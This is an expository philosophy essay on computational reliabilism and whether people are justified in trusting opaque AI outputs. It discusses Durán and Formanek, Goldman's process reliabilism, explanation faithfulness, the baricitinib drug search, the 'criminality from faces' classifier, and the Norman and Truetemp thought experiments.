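# Computational Reliabilism and Justified Deference to Opaque AI Reasoning

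## What it means to trust a system whose reasoning no one can follow

Computational reliabilism is a theory in epistemology, the study of knowledge and reasonable belief. It holds that a person can reasonably accept a computer's output when the process that produced it mostly gives true results, even if nobody can follow that process from beginning to end. Durán and Formanek proposed the theory for computer simulations, such as epidemic models, in *Grounds for trust* (2018), and Durán extended it to machine learning in *Beyond transparency* (2025). Opponents hold that the person must also grasp the reasons for the output.

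In a hypothetical case, a doctor gives an AI system the records and unusual chest scan of a patient with a dry cough and tiredness. The system diagnoses sarcoidosis, a disease in which small clumps of inflamed cells form in the lungs and other organs. In tests on several thousand earlier patients whose illnesses other doctors had since confirmed, about 95% of the system's diagnoses were right, a better record than the doctor's own on such cases. But neither she nor the engineers who built the system can follow how it reached this diagnosis. The system is opaque, meaning that people cannot access, or cannot fully check, the steps from its input to its output.

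Justification is what makes a belief reasonable to hold, whether or not it is true. If she had drawn the word "sarcoidosis" out of a hat and happened to be right, her belief would be true but unjustified. If this patient is one of the five in a hundred that the system gets wrong, her belief is false but may well be justified. Philosophers disagree about what else to say about justification, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* traces part of the disagreement to the word itself. "Justification" suggests having good reasons, or even giving them, while reliabilists use it for whatever ties a belief firmly enough to the truth.

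A doctor defers to an AI system, much as people defer to experts, when she believes its diagnosis without working out for herself what is wrong with the patient. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) considers a strict policy on which the system's output replaces the doctor's own reasons for and against the diagnosis. The argument for this policy is that if the system has a better track record than she does, adding her own judgment could make the result worse. Lange prefers a policy on which the output is a strong reason that the doctor adds to her own. The track-record argument shows only that the doctor alone does worse than the system alone. Whether the two together do worse than the system alone depends on whether they make their mistakes about the same patients.

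A person can also lose her justification for a belief. Philosophers call information that removes or weakens it a defeater, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* illustrates the main kinds. Mary sees what looks like a sheep in a field, but the owner tells her that there are no sheep in it. This is a rebutting defeater, because it gives her a reason to think her belief is false. A visitor to a factory sees widgets that look red, but the superintendent tells him that red lamps are shining on them. This is an undercutting defeater, because the widgets may still be red, but their looking red is no longer evidence that they are. For the doctor, a laboratory culture that grows tuberculosis bacteria would rebut the diagnosis of sarcoidosis. Learning that the testers had left out patients with old lung scars, which her patient has, would undercut it. An unnoticed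 fault in the scanner may keep her from knowing that the patient has sarcoidosis, but it does not make her belief unreasonable.

### Opacity

The standard definition of epistemic opacity comes from *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2008), the philosopher Paul Humphreys's reply to two critics who thought that simulations raised few if any new philosophical problems. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". What counts as relevant varies from person to person. For example, one mathematician may need a step in a proof that another finds too trivial to mention.

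Opacity of this sort is common and can often be removed. A blood test, for example, may be opaque to a doctor until a colleague explains the chemistry. Humphreys therefore defined a stronger notion, in which a process is *essentially* opaque to a person if her nature makes it impossible for her to know all the relevant elements. Humphreys argued that most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to human beings because the computations are too fast and too complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand in practice. Humphreys held that the limits that matter are those of actual human scientists, and dismissed as a fantasy the reply that people could in principle work everything out without a computer.

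Durán and Formanek explain "knowing the elements" of a process by treating the process as a justification, something like an argument with premises, steps and a conclusion, and the relevant elements as its steps. A person can fail to know the steps because she has no access to them, for instance if the machine produces and discards them faster than she can read. She can also have access to every step but be unable to survey them, that is, to check them all in the time available. (Their formal definition joins the two conditions with "and", but their discussion treats either failure as enough to make the process opaque.) A programmer who knows a processor's circuits can account for every step of a program that prints a greeting on a screen, so that program is not opaque to her. Accounting for every step of most scientific programs would take far too long.

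The doctor has no access because she sees only a scan go in and a word come out. The engineers have access, since they can record every multiplication the system performs, but they cannot survey the record. The restatement fits a simulation better than a diagnostic system. A simulation works out the consequences of equations that scientists wrote down, so someone with enough time could check each step against a rule. A trained neural network can perform every multiplication correctly and still give the wrong diagnosis, so checking the arithmetic would not show whether the steps give a good reason to believe anything about a patient's lungs.

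Julian Newman argued that opacity is a symptom of bad engineering and that well-designed software is not opaque. Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering hides detail on purpose, so that a programmer working at one level can ignore the level below. If they are right, anyone who thinks justification requires surveying every step must conclude that people are not justified in believing the results of most computer simulations, and that the doctor is not justified in believing her diagnosis. Durán and Formanek reject that requirement, but whether they can depends on what justification requires of the believer.

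### Internalism, externalism and reliable processes

Internalists hold that believers must be able to access what justifies their beliefs through reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* explains the view using duplicates, two thinkers who are alike on the inside and are therefore justified in believing the same things. Suppose two doctors have read identical test reports and received identical diagnoses, but the company behind the second doctor's system made up its figures. Neither doctor can tell. For an internalist, either both are justified or neither is. Part of the view's appeal is the idea that justification means meeting one's duties as a thinker, and the second doctor has been no more careless than the first.

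Externalists hold that whether a belief is justified can depend partly on facts the believer cannot access, such as whether the source is reliable, so one doctor's belief may be justified when the other's is not. Some externalists would say that the second doctor is blameless and has an excuse for her belief, which is less than a justification. Externalism denies only that justification depends entirely on what the believer can access, so it includes a wide range of views. An externalist can also place conditions on the believer's mind, for example that she have no reason to distrust the source.

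Computational reliabilism builds on an externalist theory called process reliabilism. *What Is Justified Belief?* (Goldman, 1979) sets out this theory by comparing good and bad ways of forming beliefs. Wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalization often lead to error, while perception, memory and good reasoning mostly lead to truth. Goldman proposed that this difference alone explains why some beliefs are justified and others are not. A belief is justified if it results from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Justification therefore comes in degrees. Someone who glimpses a mountain goat from far away is less justified in believing that it is a goat than someone who gets a good look from 30 yards. The process need not be perfectly reliable, and Goldman declined to say exactly how reliable it must be. The believer also need not know that the process is reliable. A person who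 has forgotten the excellent evidence for a belief may be unable to defend it, but the belief is still justified.

Even Goldman thought that reliability alone was not enough for justification. In his example, Jones has accurate memories of being seven. His parents, whom he has every reason to trust, falsely tell him that he had amnesia at that age and that the memories are fabrications. Jones keeps believing his memories. His memory is reliable, but he is ignoring strong evidence against it, and he does not seem justified. Goldman therefore added the condition that the believer must not have another reliable process available, such as weighing evidence she already has, that would have led her to give up the belief. If a colleague has warned the doctor that the system misreads images from the hospital's new scanner, she cannot justify trusting its readings of those images by citing the 95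 percent figure. Critics have since raised harder cases, in which people have reliable powers they know nothing about.

Goldman also restricted the theory, with some hesitation, to processes inside the believer's own nervous system, which excludes a diagnostic system. Read strictly, the 1979 theory applies to the doctor's habit of believing the system's outputs, and the system is only part of the environment in which that habit is reliable or unreliable. Durán and Formanek instead treat the computer itself as the reliable process. The relevant evidence is then about the machine, such as validation studies and expert scrutiny, which Durán calls reliability indicators.

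### Two meanings of "internal"

Durán presents computational reliabilism as an externalist theory and contrasts it with transparency, an approach "internal to the algorithm". Under transparency, a person is justified in believing an output when someone has shown which functions, variables and data led to it, and she has reasons to believe that this account is correct. Computational reliabilism looks for justification outside the algorithm, for instance in a comparison of the system's predictions with clinical data from earlier patients. External here means outside the algorithm, whereas for epistemologists it means outside the believer's mind, or outside what she can find there by reflection.

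The boundary of the algorithm is different from the boundary of the doctor's mind. A validation report is outside the algorithm, but once the doctor has read it, what she learned is in her mind and she can cite it in her defense. She can't reach the network's numerical weights by reflection, even though they are inside the algorithm. So a doctor who accepts the diagnosis because she knows the system was right in 95 of 100 tests has given up on transparency without becoming an externalist, and an internalist could call her justified.

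To tell internalists from reliabilists, we need a case where the user has not seen any evidence that the system is reliable. A doctor might trust the system out of habit without ever having seen a test result, although the results exist and are good. Durán's definition counts her belief as justified, since it requires only that the algorithm be reliable and that people specified, coded and maintained it with the help of reliability indicators. She doesn't have to know any of this. Durán's theory is thus externalist about both the machine and the believer, because justification requires neither access to the algorithm's reasoning nor awareness of the evidence for its reliability. An argument against transparency supports only the claim about the machine, so the claim about the believer needs a separate argument.

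### Explanation as report and as argument

The system may also supply an explanation. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) gives the example of a computer that rejects a credit card application. An applicant who asks why wants to know both what caused the rejection and what reasons would justify it. An explanation can be a report of how the system produced its answer or an argument for the answer, with reasons that a reader can check, and readers easily assume that one text is both.

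The standard for a report is faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes what produced the output. Nobody can judge this from the text alone, so researchers look for indirect tests. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes showing an observer a model's answer, with and without the explanation, and asking the observer to predict the model's answer to a slightly altered question. A faithful explanation should improve the predictions. For example, if enlarged lymph nodes decided a diagnosis and the explanation includes this, an observer who reads it should predict a different diagnosis for a similar patient with normal nodes.

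An argument must have true premises that support its conclusion, whatever its source. For example, the explanation might be a heat map, an image that colors the parts of the scan that most influenced the output, and it might correctly highlight a small label printed in the corner. The label comes from one hospital's lung clinic, where many patients have sarcoidosis. The map is an excellent report of what influenced the output, but it is worthless as an argument because a label has no bearing on what is wrong with this patient. The map is still useful to the doctor because it gives her an undercutting defeater, a reason to doubt that the output is good evidence for the diagnosis.

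Now imagine that the system instead writes a paragraph supporting its diagnosis of sarcoidosis. The paragraph lists enlarged nodes on both sides of the chest, high blood calcium, a biopsy that found the typical clumps of cells, and negative cultures for tuberculosis. The doctor confirms each finding in the records and knows from her training that together they point to sarcoidosis. But the label produced the diagnosis, and the system composed the paragraph afterwards, so the paragraph is a good argument for the diagnosis but a false report of how the system reached it. If the doctor now believes the diagnosis because of the findings, she is justified, but she is no longer deferring to the system, because she has judged the question herself with some prompting. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, makes a related point about science using the distinction between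 the context of discovery, in which someone arrives at an idea, and the context of justification, in which someone supports it. If an opaque network leads scientists to a result that they go on to justify in other ways, the network's opacity need not count against the result.

All this depends on the checking. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that an explanation can be fluent and persuasive yet miss what influenced the output. It may then conceal a spurious correlation like the one with the label. Even checked premises give the doctor only limited protection, because an argument can omit relevant evidence. If the records also contained a finding that pointed to lymphoma, every sentence of the paragraph could be true and she could still reach the wrong diagnosis.

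*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues that no combination of a faithful report on a model and a good track record justifies a claim about causes or mechanisms in the world. The report describes the model, and the track record shows how well the model's outputs match the world. The paper's claim seems right for a scientist who wants to know how sarcoidosis arises, because she will not learn that from a heat map and an accuracy figure. But the doctor only needs to know which disease her patient has, and a process that is usually right about that might justify her belief without telling her anything about mechanisms.

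## Computational reliabilism and the case for trusting reliable processes

According to Durán and Formanek's computational reliabilism, if a person S believes a proposition p at a time t as a result of m, and m is a reliable computer simulation, then S's belief in p at t is justified. They take this wording from Goldman, replacing "reliable process" with "reliable computer simulation". They also borrow his espresso example to explain why reliability is valuable. Getting a good espresso from a reliable machine makes a good espresso tomorrow more likely, while getting one from a faulty machine is luck. Similarly, if a reliable simulation gives a trustworthy result today, its next result will probably be trustworthy too.

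The proposition p may be particular, for example that Arctic temperatures will rise, or general, for example that the simulation's results are correct. The principle fits particular propositions better, because a climate simulation produces temperatures but not the further claim that they are right. A scientist who believes that claim has usually compared the temperatures with measurements.

The principle also leaves open how to tell whether a simulation is reliable. Durán and Formanek name four sources of reliability: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

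### The four sources

Durán and Formanek regard verification and validation as a much stronger reason to trust a program than expert opinion. In verification, programmers check that the program solves the scientists' equations correctly, for example by running an epidemic model on a case simple enough to solve by hand. In validation, they compare the program's results with measurements, such as the number of people who caught flu in an earlier winter. A program can pass verification but fail validation if it correctly solves equations that don't describe the epidemic accurately.

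In robustness analysis, scientists build several different models of the same thing and check which results they share. Durán and Formanek cite a comparison by Marco Ajelli and colleagues of two simulations of a flu-like epidemic in Italy. One simulation represented each inhabitant separately, with realistic contacts, while the other divided the country into cells around airports and assumed that people within a cell mix evenly. They gave similar dates for the epidemic's peak, although the share of the population infected was 5% to 10% larger in the cell-based simulation. Durán and Formanek conclude that researchers have good reason to trust the simulated timing. This seems too quick, because both simulations started from the same initial conditions, and two models that share a mistake can give the same wrong result. Durán and Formanek themselves describe the outcome of a robustness analysis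 as conditional. If something has the structure that the models share, it will behave as they do, so researchers still have to find out whether Italy has that structure.

Programmers also learn from what has worked before. For example, a programmer simulating a computer network can arrange it as a ring or a star. There is no standard method for choosing, so she builds a prototype of each and measures their performance, and later programmers can use her results. Failures are just as useful, and Durán gives the example of Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose makers tested its software too little. It gave patients overdoses, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup mechanism to prevent the harm.

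Expert knowledge is a weak source of reliability on its own, because an expert's judgment can be idiosyncratic. Experts choose a simulation's assumptions and decide what range of results is believable. Ajelli and colleagues, for instance, expected the mismatch of 5% to 10% because they knew how assuming even mixing would affect the results. Durán and Formanek think that climate science has to rely more on expert judgment because data for validation are scarce. They offer no way to measure how much reliability each source adds.

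### Who has to give reasons

Under Goldman's theory, a process can justify beliefs even if nobody knows it is reliable. Durán and Formanek think this leaves out much of what scientists do, such as arguing over whether a validation method is sound. They also point out that a simulation may depend on an earlier process that is unreliable. Their example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which simulates how a city can divide into separate neighborhoods as households move. The simulation starts by scattering households at random. If the program that generates the random numbers is faulty, nobody should trust the result, even if the rest of the simulation works well.

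They therefore partly restore the rule, which reliabilists reject, that a method can justify a belief only if the method itself is justified. The rule applies to whoever calls a checking method reliable, not to the person who uses the simulation. The doctor may believe the diagnosis of sarcoidosis without being able to defend the system. But an engineer who tells the hospital that the test on earlier patients was good has to give reasons, for instance that those patients resembled the hospital's own.

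Whether this brings internalism back depends on whose belief the reasons are supposed to justify. Durán and Formanek write that the checking methods must be reliable, and then, as if it were the same thing, that someone must have shown them to be reliable. Suppose the engineer's test was excellent but nobody has ever defended it. If the doctor's justification requires such a defense, she is not justified. Her justification would then depend on more than a reliable process, though this would not be internalism as epistemologists understand it, since she could not discover by reflection that the defense was missing. If instead the reasons are needed only to justify the engineer's own belief that her test is good, the doctor is still justified, and internalism returns only for the people who vouch for the system. This second reading better fits Durán and Formanek's example of a researcher who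 thinks a verification procedure is reliable and has to say why.

On this reading, it also matters less where the chain of reasons ends. The engineer cites a statistical method, a statistician defends the method with a theorem, and the theorem may rest on a proof that only a computer has checked. Durán and Formanek admit in a footnote that they cannot say where this stops. That would be a serious problem for the theory if the doctor's justification depended on the whole chain, because the skeptic they set out to answer could use it to renew the challenge. If the justification depends only on the system's being reliable, the problem limits how far engineers can defend their claims but does not weaken the doctor's justification. In practice, engineers stop at a method that nobody in the dispute doubts, which ends the dispute but does not prove that the method is reliable.

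### Reliability as a propensity

Durán's later chapter applies the theory to algorithms of all kinds and treats reliability as a propensity, meaning a standing tendency to produce true results. Durán and Formanek had allowed it to be either this or a long-run frequency of true results. Durán follows the philosopher William Alston, for whom a reliable instrument is one that would usually give good results if it were used on an appropriate range of cases. On this view, a diagnostic system can be reliable before it has any track record, and a bad system that gets its first twenty patients right by luck is still unreliable.

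Durán says that little in the chapter depends on this choice, but it helps to explain why the theory needs so many indicators. If reliability is a propensity rather than a track record, a system's past results can't establish it on their own. They are only evidence of how the system would do with new patients, and other evidence can also count for or against its reliability. In the final version of the chapter, published in 2026, Durán also applies the propensity more broadly, to an "algorithmic system" that includes the people and practices around the program.

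Durán sorts the indicators into three types. Technical indicators concern how well the program performs and how carefully it was built, including its accuracy, error rates and handling of data. Scientific indicators concern whether its makers drew on accepted theories, concepts and expertise. Social indicators concern how its outputs fare when other people debate, test and try to replicate them. Most of the 2018 sources now count as technical, while expert knowledge counts as scientific. Durán gives the indicators no fixed weights and expects their importance to vary with the field and the purpose. The indicators may also show only that a system is reliable in one place. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, did well in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched the judgment of local doctors.

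Durán writes that the indicators confer reliability, but only some of them do. If engineers remove mislabeled scans from the training data, for example, the system will probably make fewer mistakes. Other indicators only reveal reliability that is already there. Testing the system on several thousand patients does not make it more accurate unless the engineers fix the faults they find. So a system could be reliable even if some of the indicators were missing.

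### The baricitinib finding

Durán's main example is a 2020 search for existing drugs that might treat COVID-19. A team led by Peter Richardson used a system from the company BenevolentAI, and it picked out baricitinib, a rheumatoid arthritis drug. The system searches a knowledge graph, a large network of recorded links between diseases, genes and drugs that draws on research papers and industry data. According to the graph, baricitinib acts on two proteins that help viruses infect cells (AAK1 and GAK) and on two others that pass on immune signals (JAK1 and JAK2). Durán reports that the other candidates acted only on AAK1.

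Durán's technical indicator is the system's use of best-first search, which follows the most promising links in a network first and has a good record on such problems. The scientific indicators are the genetics, disease biology and drug chemistry in the graph. To show what they add, Durán imagines a second system, BenevolentAI*, that proposes the same drug from patterns in data, with no biology built in. Durán calls this "just a bunch of data analysis" and argues that researchers could not accept its proposal at face value. They would first have to fit it into what they know about COVID-19 and run clinical trials.

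The social indicators come from the debate that followed. Favalli and colleagues warned that by blocking JAK1 and JAK2, baricitinib would also weaken one of the body's defenses against viruses and could expose patients to other infections, such as shingles. The danger was greatest for people with weak immune systems. Richardson's team largely accepted the concern, and Durán reports that further laboratory tests confirmed their belief in the drug.

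All this shows how scientists came to accept one output, but it shows much less about whether the system is reliable. Reliability depends on the proportion of outputs that are true, and Durán does not report how many of the system's other suggestions worked. If it proposed fifty drugs and only one helped, it would still be useful for generating ideas, but too unreliable to justify believing that a drug works because the system suggested it. As Duede's point about discovery implies, once clinical trials show that a drug works, it no longer matters where the idea came from. Before any trials, Richardson was probably justified in believing only that baricitinib was worth testing.

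The example also makes computational reliabilism harder to separate from transparency. Someone has to look inside a knowledge graph to find out whether it contains sound biology, and Durán introduces the graph as a way to make the system transparent. So not all the scientific indicators can be external to the algorithm. In *Transparent AI*, Mishra (2021) raises a related objection to an earlier, medical version of the theory, welcoming the reliabilist approach but arguing that it underestimates what some transparency methods can add to our knowledge. A reliabilist could accept this, because looking inside a system may provide good evidence that it is reliable, even if doing so isn't required.

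### The classifier of "criminal" faces

Durán uses a face classifier as an example of an accurate system that does not justify belief in its results. Wu and Zhang (2016) defend the experiment behind it in *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*. They trained four programs to tell criminals from other men, using identity photos of 1,856 Chinese men aged 18 to 55, cropped to the face. Police sources supplied the 730 photos of criminals, though 330 of these men were wanted suspects. The other 1,126 photos came from the internet. The best program, a type of neural network common in image recognition, correctly classified 89.51% of the photos held back from its training.

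Durán's claim that the network was right about 95% of the time, which the 2026 version repeats, is a misreading. Wu and Zhang also report an AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.9540. The network gives each photo a score, and the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen criminal's photo scores higher than a randomly chosen non-criminal's. Accuracy also depends on the cutoff used to sort the photos into two groups. Even with a perfect AUC of 1, if the cutoff were so high that no photo reached it, the network would call every man a non-criminal and be right only 61% of the time. The mistake does not affect Durán's argument, which is supposed to hold for any score.

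Wu and Zhang's own calculation is more damaging. In reply to alarmed press coverage, they worked out what a positive result would mean for an ordinary man. They assumed that 0.36% of people are criminals and that the network flags 89% of criminals and 7% of everyone else. Out of 100,000 men, the network would then flag about 320 of the 360 criminals and about 6,975 of the others. Only 4.39% of the flagged men would be criminals, so someone who believed the network each time it flagged a man would be wrong about 96 times in 100. Under Goldman's original theory, beliefs formed this way are unjustified, even without evidence from criminology.

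Durán objects instead that what counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions, while the network uses only facial features, not criminal psychology or research on crime. Another of Durán's objections is that researchers can manufacture high accuracy by selecting their data and tuning the network's settings. Durán concludes that Wu and Zhang are not justified in believing that someone is a criminal because of his face, however accurate the network is. Ptolemy's astronomy, which put the Earth at the center, also made accurate predictions but was wrong about how the planets move.

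The comparison with Ptolemy conflates two beliefs. An astronomer who used Ptolemy's tables to predict where Mars would be next month was justified in expecting to see it there, because the tables were usually about right. Their accuracy did not justify her in believing that Mars circles the Earth. Wu and Zhang likewise both classify individual men and announce a "law" that the faces of non-criminals resemble one another more than the faces of criminals do. The failure of Ptolemy's theory is a reason to be cautious about the law, but it does not show that an accurate classifier cannot justify beliefs about individual men.

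Durán also accuses Wu and Zhang of circular reasoning for using the network's inner functions to justify its outputs. But they got their accuracy score by comparing the outputs with labels from outside the network, and accuracy is one of Durán's own technical indicators. So the case shows a system with one good indicator and several bad ones, not a failure of transparency. If reliability means mostly true outputs, it is not obvious why the good indicator isn't enough.

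### Why an accurate system might need scientific backing

One answer is that the network might not score as well outside the test. All the criminals' photos came from the police and all the others from the internet, so any difference between the two sources would have helped the network to sort them. Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020), in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*, showed how large this effect can be. They took 1,721 police mugshots and 1,721 photos from a public collection of faces, trained a simple classifier on 60% of them and tested it on the rest. It scored 95.86%, but it had learned to tell one collection of photos from the other. When they ran it on 689 photos from a third collection, in which they expected almost nobody to have a criminal conviction, it labeled 63% of them criminal.

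Wu and Zhang had tried to rule out errors of this sort. When they assigned the labels at random, accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that the original result did not come from overfitting to accidents of the training data. But shuffling the labels also breaks any link between the labels and the sources of the photos, so this test could not have exposed the problem. They also trained programs only on the positions of facial points, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, which do not depend on the camera. The best of these programs was still about 84% accurate.

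That is their best evidence, and it makes it unlikely that the programs were only detecting differences between cameras. But the men's expressions may have differed too. Most of the non-criminals' photos were official portraits for the websites of organizations such as law firms, where people have a reason to look pleasant. A smile widens the angle from the tip of the nose to the corners of the mouth, and that angle was on average 19.6% smaller for the criminals. Wu and Zhang reply that their Chinese students and colleagues saw no smiles in the typical non-criminal faces, though they found them somewhat more relaxed.

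A reliabilist can therefore ask for scientific backing and still hold that reliability means mostly true outputs, because the backing is evidence of whether a score will last. Durán, van der Vloed and colleagues (2024) come close to this in *From understanding to justifying* when they write that scientific indicators "capture our prior belief" that a system's task is possible at all. Suppose that, before seeing the score, someone puts the chance that faces reveal criminality at 1 in 1,000, and the chance that the two sets of photos differ in some irrelevant but detectable way at 1 in 10. Either would produce a high score, so after seeing one she should still consider the irrelevant difference a hundred times as likely as a link between faces and criminality. She already knows that people can recognize each other by voice, however, so the same score from a system that identifies people by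 voice would be good evidence that the system can do it too.

Researchers also need background knowledge to say what a true output would be. Wu and Zhang later admitted that taking court convictions at face value was "a serious oversight". If courts convict some men partly because of how they look, a network could match the verdicts closely by reproducing the courts' prejudice. Bowyer and colleagues imagine five photos of one person, taken before any thought of a crime, after the decision to commit it, after the crime, in prison and after release. Anyone building such a classifier must decide which of the five to label criminal, and it is hard to think of a good reason for any choice.

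None of this supports Durán's stronger claim that the network's accuracy makes no difference. Bowyer and colleagues suggest a fairer test, using pairs of identical twins of whom only one has a criminal record. Suppose a network unexpectedly picked out the right twin 95% of the time, in many countries, and the convictions were sound, but nobody had a theory of how it did so. The network would meet Durán's definition of a reliable algorithm, which is one that produces true outputs most of the time. If Durán still denied that anyone could be justified in believing its outputs about such twins, justification would depend on something other than reliability, and the theory would no longer be a form of reliabilism. It seems better to treat scientific backing as strong evidence of reliability that other evidence can sometimes replace.

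### Drugs that worked before anyone knew why

Doctors often rely on other evidence when they don't know how a treatment works. They gave patients aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have prescribed lithium to stabilize mood for decades although its mechanism is still uncertain. *Physicians’ required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, a 2025 systematic review, reports an argument that draws on such cases. Its proponents say that doctors have always worked under uncertainty and used treatments they could not explain, so opaque AI is not radically different from the rest of medicine. They doubt that doctors need to fully understand how an AI system works.

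This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a doctor must know how something works before she can reasonably rely on it. Theories about mechanisms have also misled doctors badly. For much of the twentieth century, surgeons treated breast cancer with radical mastectomy, which removes the breast, the chest muscles beneath it and nearby lymph nodes, on the theory that taking more tissue would keep the cancer from coming back. Clinical trials eventually showed that less drastic treatment worked as well.

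But the argument counts against Durán too. If good results justified doctors in believing that aspirin relieves pain, a lack of theory is not enough to condemn the face classifier. The two cases differ in the quality of their tests. In a randomized trial, chance decides which patients get the drug, so the two groups should not differ in any other systematic way, and if one group does much better, the drug is probably the reason. In Wu and Zhang's data, the criminals' photos came from different sources than the other men's. Without a theory behind a system, its makers need a test that separates the thing they care about from whatever happens to go with it, as the comparison of twins would.

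The analogy between drugs and AI systems has a weakness, however. A randomized trial can show that a drug makes patients better, even if nobody knows how. A test on old records shows only that a system's outputs tend to match the outcomes in those records. Durán discusses a neural network, studied by Rich Caruana and colleagues, that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. The rating was accurate, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care and fewer of them died. A doctor who took it to mean that they could safely go home would have made a terrible mistake. Durán concludes that good technical and scientific indicators are not enough without social scrutiny. Another way to describe the case is that the output was true as a prediction of what happens under usual care and false as a statement of how much care the patients needed. The physicians' scrutiny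 showed which of these beliefs the system could support. (Even a justified belief about a patient's risk does not settle what the doctor should do.)

### Faces and voices in court

Durán and colleagues also apply the theory to criminal trials, where experts already use opaque systems to compare faces and voices. Suppose the police have a recording of a threatening phone call and a recording of a suspect. The system gives the pair a similarity score, and the expert looks at how common such a score is among pairs of recordings of the same person and among pairs of different people. If 20% of the same-person pairs and 0.1% of the different-person pairs have a score in that range, the likelihood ratio is 200, which means the score is 200 times as likely if the suspect made the call as if someone else did. The expert has to justify this ratio, but whether the suspect made the call also depends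 on the rest of the evidence.

The main technical indicators are tests on recordings that resemble the ones in the case. If the experts have tested a system only on native speakers of American English, they do not know how well it will handle a foreign accent, and if they overlook noise on the phone line, they may compute the ratio from the wrong recordings. As their scientific indicator, Durán and colleagues cite the everyday knowledge that faces and voices identify people. This knowledge is enough to distinguish these systems from the classifier of criminals. It is weaker support for comparing a blurred security camera image with a passport photo, because the blur may remove identifying information, so trust in that comparison has to rest mainly on the technical tests.

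Durán and colleagues expect judges and jurors to rely mainly on social indicators, such as peer review, professional standards and the expert's certification, because these are the easiest for a layperson to check. They note that anyone could have found out that Wu and Zhang's study had not been peer reviewed. In a very similar study, Hashemi and Hall reported 97% accuracy in telling criminals from non-criminals, using mugshots from one database for the criminals and photos from other sources for everyone else. But this study did appear in a peer-reviewed journal from a well-regarded publisher, Bowyer and colleagues report, and the journal and the researchers later agreed to retract it. Until the retraction, a juror who relied on peer review would have trusted the study.

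Durán and colleagues acknowledge other limits. A company may keep the details of its system secret, so that only a few indicators determine whether it is judged reliable, a problem they call the "tyranny of the few". They also know of no objective way to weigh better accuracy against more representative data or closer scrutiny. Humphreys has argued that a single egregious error, such as identifying the wrong suspect, can be reason to stop calling a system reliable even if it is almost always right. Durán (2025) replies to this objection in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*.

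The forensic proposal also differs from Durán's chapter in its account of justification. The chapter does not require the believer to know anything about the indicators. In the forensic article, a person is justified if she has reasons that support the belief, which an internalist could accept. This change suits a courtroom, where a lawyer can ask an expert why she trusts her system, and an expert who could not explain her trust, even if it was justified, would be of little use to the jury. Durán and colleagues grant that a full explanation of how an algorithm works, if anyone could give one, would increase the justification for believing its output, but they deny that justification requires one.

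## The case that a person must grasp the reasons

A doctor who reads that a system diagnosed about 95% of its test patients correctly has a reason to believe its next diagnosis, but she doesn't know why it diagnosed this patient with sarcoidosis. Someone who says she needs reasons before she may believe the diagnosis could be making either of two demands, neither of which Durán's chapter makes. The modest demand is that she have reasons to think the system reliable, and the test report gives her some. The strong demand is that she grasp the reasons for this particular diagnosis, which no test report will give her.

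Critics of opaque AI usually make the strong demand. Some famous objections to reliabilism are about belief and support the modest demand at most, though they seem to support the strong one. The better arguments for the strong demand start from what people need in order to understand an answer, act on it or challenge it.

### Norman and Truetemp

In 1980 the philosopher Laurence BonJour imagined Norman, a man with completely reliable clairvoyance who has no evidence for or against clairvoyance in general or his own power. One day his clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York City, though he has nothing else to go on. On Goldman's basic principle, Norman is justified. BonJour thought he plainly was not, because as far as Norman can tell, the President might just as well be in Chicago. It is therefore irrational of him to settle on New York, and a power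 he knows nothing about does not make it less so. BonJour was attacking the externalist idea that a believer need not have "any cognitive grasp at all" of the reason her belief is likely to be true (quoted in Hauptli 2013, *Supplement to Lectures on BonJour's Structure of Empirical Knowledge*).

In Keith Lehrer's 1990 example, Mr. Truetemp is in the hospital for an operation when someone implants a "tempucomp" in his head without his knowledge. The device is an accurate thermometer connected to his brain. When it is 31 degrees outside, he finds himself believing that it is 31 degrees, and he never asks why. Lehrer thought Truetemp does not know the temperature, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that his belief seems blind and therefore unjustified.

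Truetemp's situation resembles that of a person with an opaque AI device. If his implant contained a diagnostic network instead of a thermometer, a doctor with the same implant could look at a scan and find herself believing that the patient has sarcoidosis, and she would usually be right. The machine is also inside the believer's head, which is roughly where Goldman's 1979 theory placed the reliable process. An ordinary user of a diagnostic system is better off than Truetemp in one respect, because she knows that a machine is involved and can ask whether anyone has tested it.

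### What Norman and Truetemp lack

Goldman's theory deals with a variant of BonJour's example in which the clairvoyant has good scientific evidence that clairvoyance does not exist. She could have weighed that evidence and would then have given up her belief about the President, so the belief fails the condition that Goldman added because of Jones and his childhood memories. Norman's case is harder because he has no such evidence. Goldman later replied that a grown man could hardly be in that position. If Norman had a reliable power of this kind, he would probably have noticed it by now, because earlier beliefs would have come to him from nowhere and turned out to be true. He remembers no such beliefs, so he has a reason to distrust his belief about the President. The reply is weaker if the power is new. If Norman had gained it that morning, there would be no earlier successes for him to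 have noticed, although he would still know that beliefs from nowhere are seldom right about where a president is.

The condition also has a limit, since Goldman thought a belief can sometimes be justified even if further inquiry would have changed it. A reliabilist who accepts this cannot fault Truetemp merely for never comparing his beliefs with the thermometer on the wall.

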